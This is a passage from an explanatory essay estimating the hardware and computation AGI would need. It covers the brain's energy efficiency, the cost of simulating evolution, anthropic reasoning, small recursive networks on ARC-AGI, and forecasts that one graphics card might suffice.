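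Cannell treats a synapse's response to a spike as a multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision. Synapses represent quantities as amounts of charge instead of digits, and he calculates that each multiplication at this precision takes about 100,000 charged particles. All the brain's synapses together would then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Sending signals along the brain's wiring would take about as much again, for a total of 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual budget at 10 watts, about half the usual figure, so the brain would be using 5 to 50 times the minimum instead of half a million times.

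The forum user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics requires none of this. A machine can recover part of the energy it uses to represent a bit, so reliability needn't take extra energy. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with amounts of charge, and the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that Cannell's method implies. Moving information has no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

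Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, including brains and current chips, which lose the energy in each bit as they compute, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. Reversible computers, which recover most of that energy, barely exist. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), the closest examples were rudimentary devices such as simple oscillators, and the transition to reversible computers could take decades even after researchers solve the fundamental problems. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Cannell therefore arises because Yudkowsky compares the brain with what physics allows, while Cannell compares it with what engineers know how to build.

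Some disagreement remains even with a different yardstick. In the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a commenter pointed out that sending a spike across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules, which the cell must then take back up, while thousands of ions cross the membrane and have to be pumped out again. The commenter couldn't see how this could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse reads a stored weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that the many particles provide the precision this takes. He accepted that a synapse would be hugely wasteful if it performed only a single yes-or-no operation.

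The brain's energy efficiency thus depends on how much useful computation a synapse performs per spike, which is also the most disputed number in Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate. Anyone who agrees with Byrnes that a spike at a synapse is worth one simple operation or less must consider the brain less efficient than Cannell does.

### Energy is not the same as computation

Knowing the brain's energy efficiency isn't enough to work out how much computation AGI needs. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule, but the computation required also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In an example from Byrnes, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. The laptop's chip performs about as many operations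 per joule either way, but the simulation needs vastly more operations. Similarly, a brain could operate at the physical limit of energy efficiency while running an algorithm that wastes 99% of its computation.

Energy also matters less to the feasibility of AGI than this debate might suggest. A commenter in the prize thread estimated that even if an AGI server needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain to match its performance, the electricity would cost well below the local minimum wage. Such a server would use about 20 kilowatts, which costs $3 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell objected that the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough for only 250 million such machines. That would limit how far AGI could spread, but it wouldn't prevent someone from building one.

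Another commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared birds with planes. Birds are very efficient in miles per calorie, but if jet fuel is cheap and you want to get from New York to London quickly, a plane is better. Similarly, a computer that is less energy-efficient than the brain could still be better if it can draw on a data centre's power supply.

Cannell distinguishes the efficiency of the brain's hardware from that of its software. His post mostly sets the software aside, and in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, where he attacks the ATP synthase passage, he lists as separate assumptions that the brain is inefficient hardware and that the mind is inefficient software. He thinks the software is fairly efficient, but calls his argument for this "softer and less quantitative" than the one about energy.

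Cannell draws part of his evidence from vision. People recognise a complex scene in between a tenth of a second and a second. Since each stage of processing in the brain takes about 10 milliseconds, the task takes only a dozen to a hundred stages, which he considers close to the fewest possible. The first layers of artificial networks trained on natural images also tend to develop the same kinds of feature detectors as the first part of the visual cortex. He takes this similarity between evolved and engineered solutions as a sign of efficiency.

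This is decent evidence about early vision, which is very old and needed by every sighted animal. It is much weaker evidence about reasoning, where Cannell has no comparable example. A process with few stages can also still take many operations, because each stage may involve billions of neurons. And similar designs may share the same faults. One of his readers objected that brains and artificial networks could both be orders of magnitude less efficient than a third method nobody has found.

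Of the brain's abilities, learning compares best with what engineers had built when Cannell wrote. GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion words, while he estimates that a person takes in perhaps 10 billion by the age of 64. Extrapolating from GPT-3 and its predecessors, he expected such models to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach rough human parity. The gap was smaller in Go. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached the level of human champions after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as Cannell thinks a professional plays in ten years, although it examined far more possible future positions for each move. These comparisons make it harder to dismiss the brain's learning method as a clumsy accident, though they don't show that the brain is near the limit for learning.

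Byrnes takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Cannell's. When people suggest better ways to organise intelligence, he usually thinks either that the brain already works that way or that the brain's design is better. He sees some obvious waste, such as the computation the brain uses for smell, which an AGI could do without, but he guesses that this is "probably a factor of 2 or something, not orders of magnitude". He separates this from the question of whether silicon suits the algorithm better than neurons do. For example, he thinks the cerebellum, which contains at least half of the brain's neurons, exists largely to make up for slow nerve signals. A machine with fast signals could perhaps leave it out without changing the basic algorithm.

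Byrnes's factor of 2 is a judgement based on the designs he has seen proposed, so it doesn't account for designs nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky's estimate of less than 1% isn't based on a calculation either, because the half-million figure is about ions and heat, and he extends it to software by analogy. The analogy has some force, because if evolution left a lot of waste in something as old as the neuron, it would be odd if it had perfected something much newer. But we can't work out how wasteful an algorithm is from an energy figure, and on present evidence a factor of 2 and a factor of 100 are both defensible.

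### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Evolution's search has inspired a more optimistic argument. In 1976, Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and he thought the existence of several intelligent species should give engineers similar confidence. The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument more formally, reasoning that evolution produced human intelligence without any miracle, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long.

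We can make this more precise by estimating how much computing power it would take to copy evolution's method, simulating a population of creatures and breeding from the most intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom attempted this calculation. They counted only animals with nervous systems and left out the evolution of cells and metabolism, because engineers can run their machines on electricity. Most of the computing in such a search would go to testing each creature, which they took to mean simulating its brain as it develops, learns and acts.

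Most animal neurons belong to small creatures. There are about 10^19 insects alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, the total is 10^24. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover tiny crustaceans, birds, mammals and everything else, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total. Before agriculture there were fewer than ten million of them, with under 10^18 neurons altogether. To replay a billion years in a single year, the simulation must run a billion times faster than life, so the computing power needed is

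10^25 neurons × 10^9 × the FLOP/s for one neuron at normal speed.

The last number depends on how detailed the model of a neuron is:

| How the simulation models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the one-year replay |
|---|---|---|
| Treats whole groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | about 10^40 |
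| Many separate compartments in each neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one appears to be a thousand times too small. A model would have to use only one operation per neuron about every 17 minutes to produce 10^31, and every model they list uses more than that.

The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. A century at that pace would bring about fifteen tenfold increases, reaching roughly 10^31 FLOP/s. That is just short of their published minimum and a thousand times below the corrected one.

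The replay would take between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. Discovering the design through evolution would therefore take at least 10^17 times as much computation as a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs over a twenty-year upbringing.

But engineers wouldn't copy evolution so faithfully, and Shulman and Bostrom list several kinds of waste they could avoid. Natural selection doesn't select for intelligence alone. A cleverer animal may need more food or take longer to mature, and where most animals die young, a greater ability to learn has little time to help. Much of selection is driven by contests unrelated to thinking, such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and doesn't exploit the tendency of similar mutations to have similar effects. An engineer could reward intelligence directly and set a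 series of gradually harder tests. The tests could be short, so the engineer wouldn't need to simulate every creature's brain for its whole life.

Nobody knows how much this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. To see how wide that range is, suppose Meta's Prometheus data centre ran the search at its peak speed of 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s:

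| Orders of magnitude saved | Time needed, starting from 10^34 FLOP/s | Time needed, starting from 10^44 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 trillion years | 7 × 10^22 years |
| 5 | 70 million years | 7 × 10^17 years |
| 10 | 700 years | 7 trillion years |
| 25 | 20 microseconds | 2 to 3 days |

If we assume the largest reduction in computation and the neuron model that needs the least of it, a gaming PC could rerun the evolution of intelligence in about five minutes. The calculation can't rule this out, although it is hard to believe.

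The total could also be higher, because the calculation covers only brains. Evolution tested them in the physical world, which didn't have to be simulated. If simulated creatures needed a realistic world, simulating it would take far more computation than simulating an abstract one, and if it had to be accurate down to its smallest particles, the search would be hopeless. Robots in the real world wouldn't help much, because they can't live faster than real time, and important developments might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that so much realism is necessary. They expect that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature.

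They conclude that the savings probably aren't large enough to make the method practical. But evolution's success would show that such a search is one way to find intelligence, and people may find others that take far less computation. The computation needed for the replay is at best an upper limit on discovery compute, just as the brain's computation is an upper limit on running compute.

### Whether Earth was lucky

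Even that upper limit assumes that one planet's worth of evolution is normally enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence instead evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, an engineer using evolution's method would have to simulate something like 10^1000 planets to be reasonably sure of success, and no computer could ever do that.

You might think that our own existence makes this unlikely. The difficulty is that on all the planets where evolution failed, there is nobody to notice. Everyone who evolves and asks the question finds that evolution succeeded on their planet, whether that happens almost everywhere or almost nowhere. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation distort what the observer sees. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules:

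- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in your reference class, which is some group you belong to, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings.
- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) tells you to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, simply because you exist. Shulman and Bostrom use it together with SSA.

A coin toss shows how SSA and SIA differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, heads and tails begin equally likely. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under SIA, tails begins 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times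 as many people. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

SIA strongly supports the optimists when applied to evolution. If intelligence arises easily, there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there are if it arises on one planet in 10^1000. According to Shulman and Bostrom, someone who accepts SIA should therefore still believe that intelligence evolves easily even if the biological evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. They add that humans' late appearance in Earth's history and the absence of visible aliens may be evidence that intelligence is somewhat harder to evolve than this argument suggests.

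Many people are suspicious of SIA because it supports strong conclusions about biology without any biological evidence. SIA also implies that if you give any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you must become certain that you live in one. Defenders of SIA may accept this, but everyone else needs evidence from biology.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, since all evolved intelligent beings would observe the same thing. Other facts about life on Earth can still be evidence, such as the intelligence of octopuses, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors.

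Memory and tool use evolved separately in several animal lines. Octopuses have both, though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Crows also evolved both, and their line split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, are another case. If getting from a worm to a crow took extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for it to happen several times on one planet.

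In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to read this. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once there are nervous systems. Or the hard part may be the last stretch, from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to a human. Or our worm-like ancestor may have had, by great luck, a kind of nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, in which case octopuses and crows inherited it too. Eyes show how this could happen, since they evolved in many lineages with very different anatomy, but all use proteins and regulatory genes that a shared ancestor already had. We also can't learn much from the fact that no other species on Earth has reached our level, because the first to do so may prevent any others, as humans perhaps did when they drove their closest relatives extinct.

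The timing of evolution provides separate but mixed evidence. Earth is 4.5 billion years old and may have only about another 1.1 billion before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this suggests intelligence is rare. He saw no reason for the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier. So it is probably much longer, and intelligence evolved on Earth in time by luck.

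The same dates limit how many lucky steps there can have been. Carter and the economist Robin Hanson define a hard step as one that would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Hanson compares such steps to locks that a burglar has to pick by trial and error within an hour. Among burglars who succeed, a lock that takes 100 hours on average opens about as quickly as one that takes a million years, because both had to open within the hour. The time left at the end tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock, so if a lot of time is left, there probably weren't many hard locks.

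The chance of completing *n* hard steps by a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power *n*. So among Earth-like planets where intelligence evolves within 5.6 billion years, the fraction where it evolves within the first 4.5 billion is about (4.5/5.6)^*n*. For seven steps this is about a fifth, close to the 21% that Hanson calculated. For a hundred steps it is about three in ten billion, so evolution can't have depended on a long series of such steps. The model also makes it very unlikely that evolution passed two or more hard steps after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago.

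The evidence from animals and from timing can't rule out a single extremely unlikely step on the way to human intelligence, and what such a step would mean for AI depends on when it occurred. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, an engineer can skip it, because a computer needs neither. If it was a feature of the first nervous systems, the engineer might be able to copy it from living animals, and models of individual neurons already predict their behaviour fairly well. The worst case is a lucky step somewhere between the crow's kind of intelligence and ours. Finding that step by blind search would require multiplying the 10^34 FLOP/s by the number of planets normally needed for the step to occur once.

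## How a machine unlike the brain could need less hardware

An engineer doesn't have to copy evolution's search or use its materials. Chips are faster and more exact than neurons, and a programmer who understands a method can program it directly, without imitating cells. A designer can also leave out abilities the machine doesn't need. Each of these differences could bring the compute needed to run the machine below the brain's level. But they overlap, so you can't multiply the reductions together.

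### Working in sequence

A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and a few unusual ones, such as those bats use for echolocation, reach 1,000. A processor ticks billions of times a second. Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that this difference matters because one processor that performs 1,000 operations a second can do the work of 1,000 processors that perform one each, by doing their jobs in turn. The slow processors can't always do the work of the fast one, because some operations need the result of the previous one before they can start.

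Looking up a name shows what the waiting costs. Suppose a list holds a billion names in alphabetical order. A fast processor compares your name with the one in the middle, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats. Each comparison depends on the result of the last, and 30 are enough, because halving a billion 30 times leaves about one. A machine that takes 100 steps a second would need 0.3 seconds. To answer sooner, it must make several comparisons at once and cut the list into more pieces at each step:

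| Steps in a row | Time at 100 steps a second | Comparisons at each step | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 seconds | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 7 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.03 seconds | 999 | 2,997 |
| 1 | 0.01 seconds | about a billion | about a billion |

A machine with slow parts can get the same answer as a faster one, but it needs extra operations to finish quickly. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does as quickly as recognising a face can take no more than about 100 sequential steps. Yudkowsky concludes that the brain must do some things in a massively parallel way that uses many more operations than a chip could use by working in sequence. He compares this to writing a word processor for a computer that runs at 100 hertz. The program might need a billion processors to be usable, but that wouldn't mean word processing inherently requires so much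 computation.

He gives no figure for the saving, probably because it is hard to find one when the saving depends on how long a chain of steps a task needs and how little time the brain has for it. In the table, the slow machine does little more than twice the necessary work with ten steps, but 33 million times as much as necessary with one. In an hour spent on a proof, a brain has time for several hundred thousand steps in a row, so we can infer little about slow, deliberate thought from the rule about 100 steps.

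The hardware that runs AI today also gets most of its speed from working in parallel. A graphics card with a peak of 10^14 FLOP/s runs at only two or three billion clock cycles a second, so it has to perform about 40,000 operations per cycle to reach that peak. If each operation had to wait for the previous one, the card would perform at most a few billion a second, and nearly all its arithmetic units would be idle. The card therefore can't run at 10^14 FLOP/s and have the advantages of working in sequence on the same task.

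Cannell made a related objection in the comments on Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Graphics cards come near their top speed only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers and use each number many times after fetching it from memory. A neuron in the cortex connects to only a few of its neighbours, so a full table of the brain's connections would be at least 90% zeros. Cannell calculates that processing all the zeros would raise the requirement from 10^14 FLOP/s to about 10^17. A card running a single mind would also use each connection strength only once per fetch, so its speed would depend on memory bandwidth. He estimates that running one mind would therefore take about 100 NVIDIA RTX 4090 gaming cards.

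His numbers are for a program that reproduces the brain's circuits connection by connection. Byrnes expects programmers to find a more compact way to do the same work, but Cannell replies that compact models have to use all their parameters all the time, which adds computation.

### Exact arithmetic and noisy cells

Precision has the same kind of asymmetry. A chip that adds exactly can imitate a component that adds inexactly by adding a random number to the result, which takes only a few operations. Imitating an exact component with inexact ones takes many more parts. If each component's answer is off by about 1% at random, averaging several answers reduces the error only with the square root of the number of components, so getting the error down to about 0.1% takes 100 components and getting it down to about 0.001% takes a million.

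Neurons could use cleverer schemes than averaging. Yudkowsky has no doubt that some arrangement of neurons could add 16-bit numbers exactly, and more efficiently than a person adding 16,986 and 11,398 in their head. But he expects that arrangement to need more synapses than a chip needs transistors, because synapses are noisier.

But general intelligence may gain little from exact arithmetic. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough to match the brain, and chip designers have been giving up precision for speed, as in the RTX 5090's "AI" operations. If AI programs benefited much from exactness, their developers would be unlikely to give it up so readily.

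A machine could still save hardware by leaving out the brain's redundancy. If the brain uses many neurons to represent one quantity because each is unreliable, a chip could store that quantity once. Byrnes quotes a forum user, AI_WAIFU, who thinks brains have vastly more connections than the information in them requires, partly to make up for neurons that misfire or die. The user also thinks these extra connections help brains learn from less data. If so, a machine without them might need less hardware but more examples.

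### Copying the method, not the cells

A larger saving might come from doing what the brain does without simulating the brain itself. Byrnes gives the example of a laptop, which can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It could also simulate a pocket calculator multiplying them, but it would then have to keep track of thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors.

The overhead depends on the level of detail, as with the loose and exact imitations of the Super Nintendo. DICE, another program, simulates every transistor in some very old games. With DICE, the fastest PC available in 2011 couldn't run even *Pong*, a 1972 game with two bats and a ball, at full speed.

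Byrnes's examples support the claim that a machine unlike the brain could need less hardware, but he doesn't justify his estimate of how much less, perhaps a factor of 100. You can't tell from a calculator or a console whether the brain's overhead is a factor of 3, 100 or 10,000.

He may also be counting some of this saving twice. Before dividing by 100, he allows one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. That estimate already leaves out the cell's chemistry, the currents through its membrane and most of what dendrites do, so it is closer to the loose console imitation than to DICE. If a spike at a synapse is one of the basic operations in the brain's method, as an addition is in a calculator's, there may be little overhead left to remove. The factor of 100 might also include some of the gains from speed and precision, since writing a method "in a sensible way" for a chip would mean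 using both.

The programmers who wrote the loose imitations also had the advantage of seeing what each game was supposed to do, and they patched an imitation when it went wrong. Nobody has a comparable description of what most circuits in the brain are for.

### Leaving things out

Byrnes expects that omitting functions such as smell would cut the hardware needed by only about half. Specialising in one task could cut it far more. The usual example is Christiano's remark that a brain much smaller than an insect's can beat people at chess.

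The remark is more clearly true of size than of computation. Byrnes compared the number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in a chess network with the number of synapses in a honeybee's brain. But a network of this type may have nearly 50 million parameters and applies most of them at each of the board's 64 squares, so evaluating a single position may take about 6 × 10^9 FLOP. By Carlsmith's mechanistic method, a bee's brain performs between 10^8 and 10^11 FLOP/s. With that much computation, the network could examine between one position a minute and 15 a second, whereas DeepMind's AlphaZero examined tens of thousands a second in its matches. Whether superhuman chess takes less computation than an insect's brain performs therefore depends on how few positions a program needs to examine.

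The comparison with people is safer, because even at 1,000 positions a second the network would use about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than the lowest mechanistic estimate for the human brain.

Christiano thought that AI systems no more sophisticated than crows could do a significant part of people's intellectual work. He was less sure about science, which he expected to make better use of the human brain than chess does, though he was unsure how much better.

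### Very small networks and hard puzzles

In 2025, some very small neural networks did well on ARC-AGI, a test designed to defeat specialised systems. The test, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help. Two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is harder, though each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public.

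The best known of these networks is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced in *Less is More*. It has two layers and 7 million parameters, and makes up for its size by using the same layers repeatedly. TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. In its standard setup, it revises the notes six times, then uses them to revise the answer. It does this three times per round, for up to 16 rounds per puzzle. A full run passes through the equivalent of 672 layers in sequence.

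Jolicoeur-Martineau compared the results with those of large language models:

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4, with thinking | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Custom system built on Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 79.6% | 29.4% |

TRM beat DeepSeek R1 with about 1/100,000 as many parameters. But parameters measure the size of a network, and a small network can still use a lot of computation if it runs repeatedly. Training TRM on the ARC puzzles took four H100 chips about three days. At peak speed, the chips could perform up to 2 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, as many as a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 24 days. People can solve this type of puzzle without practice.

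CompressARC, an even smaller network with 76,000 parameters, is better evidence that a machine could need little computation. It has no earlier training, so it starts each puzzle with random parameters and trains only on that puzzle, for about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070 gaming card. Chollet and colleagues report that it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The card's peak speed is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so each attempt takes at most about as much computation as a brain would do in 35 seconds at 10^15 FLOP/s.

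*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that part of the score of a published version of TRM came from voting. The standard procedure runs the network on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, for example with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and picks the most common answer. Voting solved 40% of the puzzles with a single final answer, while one run on each original puzzle solved 29.25%.

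TRM receives a label with each puzzle and learns a separate set of numbers for every label. The researchers' most damaging result was that its score fell to zero when they replaced the label with a blank or random one. They suggest that the label may retrieve a stored program for that puzzle, which the rest of the network then carries out, though they didn't look inside the network to check. The test puzzles' labels were not among those of the training puzzles, so TRM hadn't simply memorised the answers. But you would presumably have to train TRM on a new puzzle's examples before it could attempt the puzzle, whereas you could just show the puzzle to a person.

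Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that most of the repetition was unnecessary after training. The first step of the recursion already scored 38.25%, compared with 40.5% at the end. Repetition helps much more with Sudoku. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) built a successor to TRM with the same number of parameters and tested it on extremely difficult Sudokus. It solved 85.1% after 8 rounds, 91.2% after 16 and 96.7% after 64. A small network run many times can thus replace a larger one on some tasks, but the benefit of repetition varies even between two kinds of grid puzzle.

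### From one task to many

The savings on one type of puzzle have not carried over well to another. The version of TRM that was best at Sudoku solved 87.4% of those puzzles but none of the mazes in another test. A version that combines information across the grid differently solved 85.3% of the mazes but only 74.7% of the Sudokus. Both versions also had to be trained separately for each type of puzzle.

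Being small helped TRM partly because it had little training data. The Sudoku test provides only 1,000 training puzzles, and when Jolicoeur-Martineau doubled the number of layers, the score fell from 87.4% to 79.5%. She suspects that larger networks fit the few examples too closely and fail on new ones. A general system has to learn from far more varied material, so a small network wouldn't have this advantage.

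Progress since then has also been modest on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test. Glass and colleagues' network scores 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. They cite a related model, with twice as many layers and twice as many passes through the training data, that scores 53.8% and 16.0%. By late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, had already scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and 54% with an added program that made it check and refine its answers.

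One approach to general ability is to combine many specialist systems. A machine that does one job at a time would need only enough computing power to run the specialist in use. Training would take more computing power, since every task would need its own specialist, and the collection would still fail at tasks its builders hadn't foreseen. Byrnes thinks people most clearly outperform AI systems on such tasks, because people can start out not knowing how to do something and then figure it out.

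Chollet and colleagues see a related problem in large models. They think a model's reasoning about a subject depends on how much it already knows about that subject, and they want methods that separate knowledge from reasoning. If that is possible, a small general reasoner might look up facts when it needs them, and some of the savings on puzzles could carry over to other work. But they list this separation among the new ideas that AGI still requires.

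General models provide more direct evidence. Byrnes compared GPT-3 with the brain's language areas, which he takes to be about a tenth of the cortex. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, those areas would use 3 × 10^12 FLOP in 0.3 seconds, his guess at how long a thought takes. Running GPT-3 forward and then backward, as in training, uses roughly 3 × 10^11 FLOP, a tenth as much. Cannell's estimate for GPT-3 was closer to 8 × 10^11, and he thought the language areas might use as little as 3 × 10^11, which would make GPT-3 and the language areas about equal.

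Cannell also compared their training. He estimates that the language areas use 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP over about 30 years, while GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP and far more text. He thinks developers traded size for data, since a smaller network can match a larger one if it trains on more examples. AI companies have plenty of text for this, whereas a child has limited time. So a model may need less computation than the brain to run because its developers used more computation and data to train it.

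*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and that Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. Fifty hours may not be far from what a ten-year-old would need. The post estimates that a child's brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s and that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is a word or part of one. At 100 tokens a second, the model would use about a twenty-fifth as much computation per second as the child's brain.

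This is better evidence than chess because nobody trained the model specifically for the game. But the figure for computation per token is a guess, and the brain figure covers everything a child does, not just playing. The evidence also comes from only one game, so it doesn't show that a model could match people across nearly all cognitive tasks with the same amount of computation.

### The case for a single graphics card

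Based on this argument, Byrnes gave a 75% chance in January 2023 that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run an AGI with John von Neumann's ability at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at at least a fifth of human speed. Both forecasts, like his estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, allow three years for improvement. That estimate is close to the RTX 4090's peak of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

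He also lists ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some important principle that the brain uses to save computation, and make up for it with much more hardware. The next most likely is a problem that he or everyone else has failed to think of. His argument about memory might also be confused, in which case AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes to store something for every synapse. Finally, people might settle on a needlessly complicated method of which only a small part is useful, though he expects that someone would soon remove the rest.

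The missing principle casts serious doubt on his forecast because he is predicting what people will build. Faster chips and exact arithmetic may make a very efficient AGI possible, but someone still has to find the program. If researchers reach AGI by scaling up an inefficient method, three years may not be long enough to discover a much better one.

Byrnes lowered his probabilities a little after Cannell criticised a draft. In June 2024, he published two corrections. He raised his upper limit on what a brain stores from 10 to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. He also accepted that learning may require much more memory than the finished knowledge does, because a learner must track many possible ideas, most of which turn out to be wrong. He kept his 75% and 85% probabilities because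 he had already left room for errors of this size.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI to need much more hardware. Their median was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s when Byrnes disputed it. By September 2025, the median of 126 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability* (2019) had fallen to 1.6 × 10^17, about the peak speed of 2,000 RTX 4090s. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^19, so even its lower end was above Byrnes's figure.

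Byrnes found only one specific argument for such high numbers in the comments on the question. Anthony Aguirre wrote that he would be surprised if evolution hadn't brought neurons within a factor of about a hundred of the Landauer limit. If they were that close, the brain's 20 watts could power an enormous amount of computation. Byrnes replied that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length just to carry a signal, without computing anything. His reply weakens the case for the higher median, but it doesn't show that a single card is enough.

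## The least hardware that could be enough

Byrnes's estimate that a single graphics card could be enough is a forecast. Establishing a true minimum would require a proof that no possible program could achieve general intelligence with less. A minimum stated only in FLOP/s would still be incomplete, because programs can use more memory to make do with less computing speed, or the reverse.

### Trading time for memory

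A look-up table stores a ready-made answer to every question. A machine could use one to reply to messages of exactly 100 characters, each a letter or a space. It would turn the message into a number, go to that place in its memory and print the answer stored there, which takes almost no arithmetic. But there are 27^100 possible messages, or about 10^143, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Most of the messages are gibberish, but even a table without them would become too large as conversations got longer. If only two characters made sense at each point, there would still be about 10^30 messages of 100 characters and 10^301 conversations of 1,000 characters. Someone would also have to work out all the answers before storing them, so the table mostly moves computation from running the machine to building it.

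Universal search goes to the opposite extreme. Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, tries every possible program on a problem whose answers a computer can check. Each program gets a share of the running time that halves with every extra bit of its length, and the search stops when one of them produces a correct answer. If a program of *l* bits can solve the problem in time *t*, the search takes up to about

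2^*l* × *t*.

The search program is short and contains no knowledge of the problem. But suppose the program it has to find is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and runs in a millisecond. The search could take 10^27 seconds, roughly three billion times the age of the universe.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI applies a similar idea to an agent that acts in the world. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, gives more weight to shorter ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI builds on a prediction method by Ray Solomonoff. Hutter (2006) reports in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that this method converges quickly and has strong guarantees. No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's method in full. A limited version of AIXI considers only programs of up to *l* bits that run for up to *t* steps,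 and needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps per decision.

Every practical design lies between the table and the search, trading memory against computation. Cannell's objection to Byrnes, that a more compact model needs more computation, is about the same trade-off. A speed of 10^14 FLOP/s might therefore be enough for a machine with a terabyte of memory but far too little for one with a megabyte.

### How much a mind has to store

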